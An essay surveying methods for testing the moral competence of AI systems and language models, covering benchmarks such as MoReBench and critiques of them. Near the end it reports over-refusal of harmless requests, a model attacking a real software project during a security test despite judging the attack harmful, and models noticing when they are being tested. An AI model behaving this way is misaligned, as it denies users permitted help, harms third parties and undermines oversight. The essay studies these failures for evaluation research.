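The makers of a benchmark must first say which ability they are testing. Judging what is right or wrong about an option, assessing the options against a standard and choosing one are different abilities. For example, a chatbot asked to turn a photograph of the user's former partner into pornography may judge correctly that this is wrong and still produce the picture.

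Baum and Slavkovik separate the same three stages in a program that moderates social media. Suppose a post contains the famous "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. The program weighs these considerations and gives 3 points to removing the post and 4 to leaving it up. If every option with a positive score is permissible, both are. The program may then leave the post up because that option scores higher, or choose between them on some other basis. A test of judging would check whether the program noticed the nakedness and the historical importance. A test of assessing would have to accept both options as permissible, and a test of choosing would check whether the program removed the post.

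It also matters whether the machine will act on its answer or advise a person. In a standard example, Hal has lost his insulin and will die unless he breaks into Carla's house and takes hers. A machine that considers this case is advising Hal, since it won't break in itself. What is right for a person may not be right for a machine in the same circumstances, so a machine that gives good advice might still act wrongly if it followed that advice itself.

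The third challenge is representing the morally relevant features. A written dilemma states that there is a boy, an adult and a signal, but a real car has to find these things in its camera images and recognise that they matter. Systems also differ in the features they use. One robot built with GenEth treats its readiness for work, which governs when it recharges, as an ethical consideration. A program that follows the laws of war may refuse to attack a cultural site without linking this rule to any general value. A single test would have to suit both systems. Dennis and colleagues also want machines to give reasons, so that someone who disagrees with a choice can still see whether the machine made it competently.

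Finally, many cases have no unique right answer. Dennis and colleagues say that most of the moral problems people face are like this, and that this is why people remember them. But if people remember cases because they are hard, they have probably forgotten far more easy ones, such as braking for a pedestrian.

Language models bring a further difficulty, because their makers keep changing them. In bin Ahmad and Takemoto's results, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 strongly favoured people who were crossing legally, with an effect of 0.7, but in later versions the effect was close to zero. Dennis and colleagues recommend recording the date, version and settings of every test and repeating the tests over time. This makes the results interpretable, though they may still be out of date when someone has to choose a product.

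### Basic competence before dilemmas

Earlier collections of test cases had little influence. A 2018 project crowdsourced a small set of examples, but left them in ordinary prose and did not evaluate how useful they were. A later set described value conflicts for a robot that cares for elderly people, again in a form that programs could not use directly. Researchers in reinforcement learning got further because they needed training data. They produced fifteen morally annotated text adventure games and a simulation of energy sharing in a smart grid. Dennis and colleagues know of no benchmark from this group that anyone outside its original team uses.

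They think the field has focused too much on dilemmas, which are engaging but give a buyer little useful information. Most people thinking of buying such a machine want to know whether it has basic moral competence. Will the car drive safely even if that makes the journey longer? Will a medical system put the patient's welfare before its makers' deals with drug companies? Will a household robot interrupt its work to stop a child falling downstairs?

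This seems the right priority. Nearly everyone accepts the answers to these questions, so they largely avoid LaCroix and Luccioni's objections. They can still be hard for a machine, and the smart home that would not evacuate failed one of them. The hard part is usually noticing the child or the conflict of interest. A written question would reveal these, so the tests should use simulations or sensor data where possible.

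### Scoring without a single right answer

Basic tests cannot cover everything, because a deployed machine will sometimes face a real dilemma. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a benchmark could accept a range of outcomes. But if the range includes both outcomes in the case of the boy and the adult, no machine can fail. One remedy is to offer more options. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey in which people preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this produced the best outcome. Another remedy is to score sets of related cases. The examiner could accept either answer about the boy but fail a machine whose answer changed when the adult became richer. Somebody still has to decide which changes should not affect the answer, but people who disagree about whether age should matter may still agree about wealth.

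Scoring the machine's reasons would allow finer distinctions. A machine might lose marks for never considering that the boy was a child, whichever person it spared. But Kierans and colleagues warn that a machine can mention a consideration without using it. They criticise one benchmark because its scoring can reward brief answers that meet its criteria but reveal little reasoning.

A standard for one setting may be the most practical choice. *Goodness behind a wheel* reports that several researchers favour combining ordinary people's intuitions with expert judgement to decide how self-driving cars should behave. Limiting the standard to traffic leaves fewer rare situations to cover, although it doesn't eliminate them. A public body can also settle a question for regulatory purposes while philosophers still dispute it, as the German commission tried to do with age. A correct answer would then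 be one that complies with the rules, and manufacturers could claim compliance without claiming that their cars were ethical.

Even a standard this narrow may require knowing why a car swerved. A car would break the German rule if it swerved to spare the boy because he was young, but might not if it swerved for another reason. An inspector could replace the boy with an old man, keep everything else the same, and see whether the car still swerved.

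## Testing the moral competence of language models

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Haas and colleagues want tests to establish why a model produces an output as well as what it produces. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated what speakers know about their language from how they use it on a given occasion.

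Suppose a hospital uses a model to help allocate organs for transplant. The model might reach acceptable verdicts in every test case by favouring the patient with the longer description, and would then go wrong when a doctor wrote more about the other patient. Haas and colleagues, quoted by UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of one co-author's university, think that proof of competence is probably the best evidence of reliable performance at scale. The co-author, the philosopher Joshua May, doesn't believe that current systems are competent, but thinks future ones might be. Competence in this sense does not require a conscience. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that current models would plainly lack competence if the word also implied motivation, responsibility and concern for others.

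### Imitation, relevance and pluralism

Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing for moral competence. One, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model can imitate moral reasoning. Models are trained on most published dilemmas and commentary on them, so a good answer may come from memorized text. Haas and colleagues recommend new cases in which following a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer, such as one involving artificial insemination within a family.

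*Moral evaluations*, a set of lecture notes by Moore and Gottlieb, uses a similar pair of cases. A man and his wife want a child, but he is infertile and does not know it. In one version, his father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it. In the other, the father donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone knows and consents. Either way, the husband will raise his own half-sibling, so a model that merely associates the story with incest may condemn both, while one that responds to deception and consent should at least treat them differently. Someone could reasonably object to the clinic version too, so the examiner has to look at the reasons the model gives as well as its verdicts.

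Another obstacle is that moral questions depend on many considerations at once. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually not if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. The proposed test changes one detail of a case at a time. The model's answer should change when the party is added, but not when the weekday changes. Deciding beforehand which details matter is easy for weekdays, but Singh's Kantian program could not do it for a liar named John Doe.

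The remaining obstacle is pluralism. Norms differ between cultures and between areas of life, and a single model can produce answers from several incompatible standpoints. For example, its answer to one user might be that adult children must take in their ageing parents, and its answer to another that they have no such duty. This could be sensible adaptation to two cultures, or the answers could have no consistent basis and simply follow the user's wording. Haas and colleagues suggest a global effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures. UAB Reporter describes pluralism as the one challenge that a clever test cannot solve. That seems right, because people would first have to agree on which answers are acceptable in each culture.

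### Verdicts that change with the labels

Haas and colleagues also warn that models are brittle, because a small change in the form of a question can reverse the answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an experiment by Takemoto that had asked language models to choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2" in Moral Machine dilemmas. When they renamed the options "(A)" and "(B)", the small model Llama 2 7B almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed.

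Some of those preferences came from how the dilemmas were arranged. In Takemoto's dilemmas about people and pets, choosing Case 1 spared the pets about three times in four, so a model that always chose Case 1 would have seemed to prefer pets. Oh and Demberg balanced the dilemmas and tested four open models on 16 forms of each, which differed only in details such as labels, order and punctuation. The most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer to all 16 forms in 12.61% of dilemmas, and none of the others exceeded 1.28%.

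These figures exaggerate the problem a little, because a single changed answer out of 16 counts as a failure. If a model changed one answer in eight at random with each rewording, all 16 answers would agree only about 13% of the time. The large model was much more consistent when choosing between people and pets than between men and women. Many people would want a model to have no preference between a man and a woman, and the answers of such a model need not be consistent. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models cannot reason morally about dilemmas, which goes further than the evidence. But the experiment does show that nobody should infer a model's values from one wording. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent, though testers would still have to check.

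### What 69 evaluations measured

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models:

| What the evaluation did | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used a fixed set of cases | 66 | 96% |
| Compared verdicts with a ground truth | 52 | 75% |
| Asked for justifications | 33 | 48% |
| Checked consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 | 41% |
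| Judged whether verdicts were reasonable | 10 | 15% |
| Tested whether the model knew when it needed more information | 3 | 4% |

Fixed cases make imitation easier, and they also leave the model little need to identify which details are morally relevant. A typical dilemma is a short paragraph in which nearly every detail matters, whereas an agent working through a company's emails has to notice that one of them reveals a fraud. Snoswell and colleagues compare using such dilemmas to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. By their count, only one of the 69 papers gave models a raw stream of information.

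None of the papers investigated whether a model's justification was the real basis of its verdict. That is the main question about competence, so the field had mostly measured performance.

Like LaCroix and Luccioni, Snoswell and colleagues doubt that most moral questions have a ground truth that examiners could use. They propose looking for reasonable agents instead, an idea they take from the political philosopher John Rawls. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. People judge each other in a similar way, and trust many colleagues whose moral views they don't share. But someone still has to decide which verdicts are acceptable, and the survey offers little guidance. It counts ten papers that judged whether verdicts were reasonable, yet later describes this part of the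 problem as untouched.

### A dispute over philosophers' rubrics

*MoReBench* (2025) introduced a benchmark that scores a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote its 23,018 criteria, which cover 1,000 scenarios. In some scenarios a person wants advice, for instance on whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In others the AI itself must act; in one, it is a research agent that could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

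Each criterion has a weight between −3 and +3. A response earns points equal to the size of the weight, ignoring its sign, for each good criterion it meets and each bad one it avoids. Its score is the percentage of possible points it earns. Suppose the rubric for the meal has three criteria: considering the friend's feelings (+3), considering honesty (+2) and advising the user to humiliate the friend (−3). A response that considers only the friend's feelings earns 3 points for that and 3 for avoiding the bad advice, which is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Another language model labels each criterion as met or not met.

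According to Lazar, the best models scored about 60–70%. In their reasoning traces, the text that models produce before answering, they did well at avoiding harmful advice, meeting 81.1% of the criteria on average, and worst at weighing considerations against each other, meeting 47.9%. These figures come from the paper's table, but its text gives lower ones. The smallest model in a family sometimes beat the largest. The makers suspect that small models write out more of their reasoning and so meet more criteria. This is a reason for caution, because a model that writes out less of its reasoning may not reason worse.

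Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, replied that nobody could tell whether 60% was good or bad. The philosophers had written rubrics and the models had written analyses, so the two had never done the same task. A philosopher who wrote an analysis might also leave out a third of the points on someone else's list. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the scenarios and measured how much of the philosophers' rubrics they captured:

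| Model | Score for an analysis | Share captured by a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

Lazar takes such results as evidence that frontier models match experts at this task. However, the last two rows make the result less impressive, because Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, came within eight points of the best model. Listing considerations is probably easy, since the measure doesn't penalise rubrics for including irrelevant points. This is a likelier explanation than that even tiny models understand these dilemmas nearly as well as philosophers. The gap between large and small models was much wider when they had to turn such points into an analysis.

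In 100 scenarios, with each of 11 models counted separately, Zhu and Lazar also found 5,748 points that only the model's rubric included and 2,542 that only the philosopher's did. But nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. On consequences, duties and roles, the models had 1,448 extra points and the philosophers had 1,330. That is still a respectable result for the models, since Zhu and Lazar had picked the scenarios where the philosophers seemed to have the most to add.

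Finally, they argue that the philosophers' criteria were too hard to meet. MoReBench's instructions required each criterion to reflect what most good responses would include, and 44% of the criteria seemed to break this rule. Some, for example, required a response to meet two conditions at once. GPT-5.4 proposed more general versions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them. With the new wording, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

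This shows that the original scores depended heavily on wording, but not that the models reason well. More general criteria are easier to meet, and every model gained between 17 and 21 points, including Gemma 3 4B, which is also very small. The scores also moved closer together. A philosopher who required a response to explain *how* a consideration affects the conclusion may have broken the instructions, but that explanation may also be what distinguishes weighing reasons from listing them.

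MoReBench includes a partial human comparison. To check its rubrics, experts wrote reasoning of about 500 words for 30 of the scenarios. The two sets of high-quality answers scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average. If this means 53% and 55%, the experts did worse than the best models, which would support Zhu and Lazar. But the scale is unclear, because the text describes scores from 0 to 100 while the printed formula gives scores from −1 to 1, on which 0.53 would correspond to about 77%. Taken literally, the formula also rewards responses for meeting the bad criteria. The experts also had to argue for an assigned conclusion and write to a set length, which the models did not have to do.

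Zhu and Lazar are therefore right that 60–70% is not evidence of poor moral reasoning. Their own figures show mainly that models know which considerations people raise. They accept that their results concern tidy written dilemmas and don't establish whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons.

### Noticing what matters

A model has to identify a consideration before it can weigh it. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tests models on five abilities: identifying the relevant features of a case, weighting them, connecting them with reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognising that information is missing. Lazar, a co-author, reports that judges who did not know the source rated the models' analyses at least as highly as people's. But the models did worse relative to the human participants when the researchers added irrelevant detail.

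That experiment used only twelve cases. For a larger one, reported in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), the researchers generated more than 4,000 cases and kept 1,000. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each case, with and without distractions such as a surrounding chat transcript. The distractions changed how many features the models listed but had little effect on the moral content of the lists.

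The test compares each model with itself, so it measures stability, not accuracy. A model that overlooked a patient's lack of consent every time would appear perfectly sensitive. Lazar acknowledges that the test may not discriminate well between capable models, although it did expose weaknesses in a very small one. He also concedes that anyone who has reduced a real situation to 500 words has already picked out most of the relevant details. His group has since labelled 190 video clips to test models on less filtered material.

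Zhu and Lazar mention a study in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. This result and the one about stable lists could both be correct, since a model might list the same features each time and still weigh them differently after reading something sad.

### Unjust rules

A competent agent should also recognise when a rule does not deserve obedience. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar asked models to help people get round unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules when doing so would harm nobody. They added control cases where refusal was justified. According to Lazar, OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both groups of cases, and xAI's Grok seldom refused in either. Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better, though every model sometimes defended rules that should not be obeyed.

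Lazar blames the models' training, not a lack of ability. That is plausible, but it means the experiment tests conduct more than understanding. A model may recognise that a rule is unjust and refuse anyway because its makers trained it to respect rules. Asking the same model whether the rule was unjust would show whether it recognised the injustice. The researchers also had to decide which rules were unjust, so they used their own judgement as the kind of ground truth that Lazar elsewhere wants to replace.

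### Preferences that fit together

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether a model's preferences are coherent. For example, a model that would rather a clinic relieved a child's pain than a museum bought a painting should also choose the clinic curing the child over the museum buying the painting. They wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, in which each rung had more of some desirable feature than the one below (or less of an undesirable one). They then had models choose between each rung and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair, reversing the order of the options half the time.

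Each pairing of a ladder with a rival statement produces a curve of seven win rates, which makes 3,000 curves for each model. A curve passes if it never falls. Win rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90% pass, but if the fifth rate were 48%, the curve would fail, because the model chose a better outcome less often than a worse one. The score is the percentage of curves that pass, so a higher score means greater coherence. Lazar's essay describes the score as the percentage that fail, but his figures only make sense on the paper's definition, since he gives 10% for a base model, which has not yet been trained as an assistant, and 70–80% for the best models.

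Reasoning before answering raised scores more than model size did. It raised the smallest GPT-5.4 model's score from 25.3% to 58.2% and the full-sized model's from 41.3% to 58.6%. The medium-sized model scored highest, at 74.3%.

A model that always chose the first option, whatever it said, would score 100% on this measure, because it would choose each rung half the time and its curves would be flat. The models in the study were not doing this, since they ordered the rungs of a ladder correctly about 97% of the time when comparing them with each other. Their preferences became incoherent only when the alternative was an unrelated statement. The test is also strict, since one changed answer out of 20 can make a curve fail, so Ajayi and colleagues also measured the overall trend. Even so, it would be hard to trust a model with a budget if it ranks a cure above pain relief but chooses the cure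 over a painting less often than it chooses pain relief over the same painting.

### Applying norms and defending judgements

Kierans and colleagues argued in their August 2026 position paper that evaluators have concentrated on comparing models' judgements with people's and neglected the norm problem, which is how to derive a verdict from a given moral theory. MoReBench covers part of this problem with 150 scenarios, each with expert-written rubrics based on one of five moral theories. Models averaged 65.9% on Kantian ethics and 64.8% on utilitarianism, but only 56.7% on David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on bargains between self-interested people. MoReBench suggests that the better-known theories may appear more often in print, in which case the difference could reflect familiarity as much as skill in applying principles.

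Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested twelve frontier models more directly in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, asking them to set out the steps from a principle to a verdict. The models scored poorly. Their own follow-up experiments suggested that much of the difficulty came from the required output format and how the task was framed. Like MoReBench, the test had made models look worse at moral reasoning than they may be.

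Two proposals from 2026 try to avoid comparing models with people. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (September 2026) measures competence by structural conditions, before anyone decides which values a model should have. Its title states its conclusion that agents built on language models lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment. Such conditions suit a pluralistic society because people with different values can all accept them, but they cannot be sufficient. An agent that always put its owner's profits above other people's lives could have perfectly orderly preferences, and it would be more dangerous than an agent with inconsistent preferences.

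*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* also describes an approach by Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, who assess whether a model's justification for a policy survives scrutiny. A critic might ask the profit-seeking agent why the owner's interests should count for more than anyone else's, and the agent would need to do more than point to its consistency. This is closer to how people test each other's moral views. But a fluent model may defend almost any position, and a justification that survives every objection may still have played no part in the decision. Examiners could check this as the inspector did with the boy, by removing the consideration the model cites and seeing whether its verdict changes, although the verdict might stay the same because another consideration also supports it.

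### Judging and acting

This evidence mostly concerns what models say about moral questions. Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from practical competence, the disposition to act on them. A person may know what is right and not do it, or do it without being able to explain why. Lazar believes that current models have analytical competence, at least for single cases, and hopes that it will help to produce practical competence. He admits that this is a bet, and that people who want to behave better do not usually start with advanced study of moral philosophy.

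Snoswell and colleagues write that models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour. They see this as an opportunity, because checking an answer is generally easier than producing one, so a model that judges conduct well could help train a model that behaves well. Whether this works will depend on the judge. If the judge rewards well-written justifications, the model being trained may learn to write them without changing what it does.

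An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, shows how wide the gap can be between a model's moral judgements and its behaviour. During a security test, a model attacked a real software project. The institute replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). When the researchers asked the model separately about the attack, it often judged that attacking would be harmful, yet it still attacked in the replays. A written test containing the same question would have recorded a correct answer, and more questions of that kind would not have revealed the danger, because the model did not lack the relevant moral knowledge.

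The obvious remedy is to observe what models do, but they may detect that they are being observed. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that one recent model usually considered whether it was being tested. This does not prove that the model behaved differently as a result. But if a model does behave better when it suspects a test, good results will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use, and examiners cannot determine by how much using the test alone.

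This is a problem for the adversarial cases that Haas and colleagues recommend. A strange story about a man, his father and a fertility clinic may be good for exposing imitation, but it hardly resembles an agent's ordinary work. Lazar suggests taking logs of real agents in which people have already found something morally relevant and checking whether a model finds it too. Such logs would be much more realistic than a written dilemma, but they would only show what the model notices, so testers would still have to let it act to find out what it does next.
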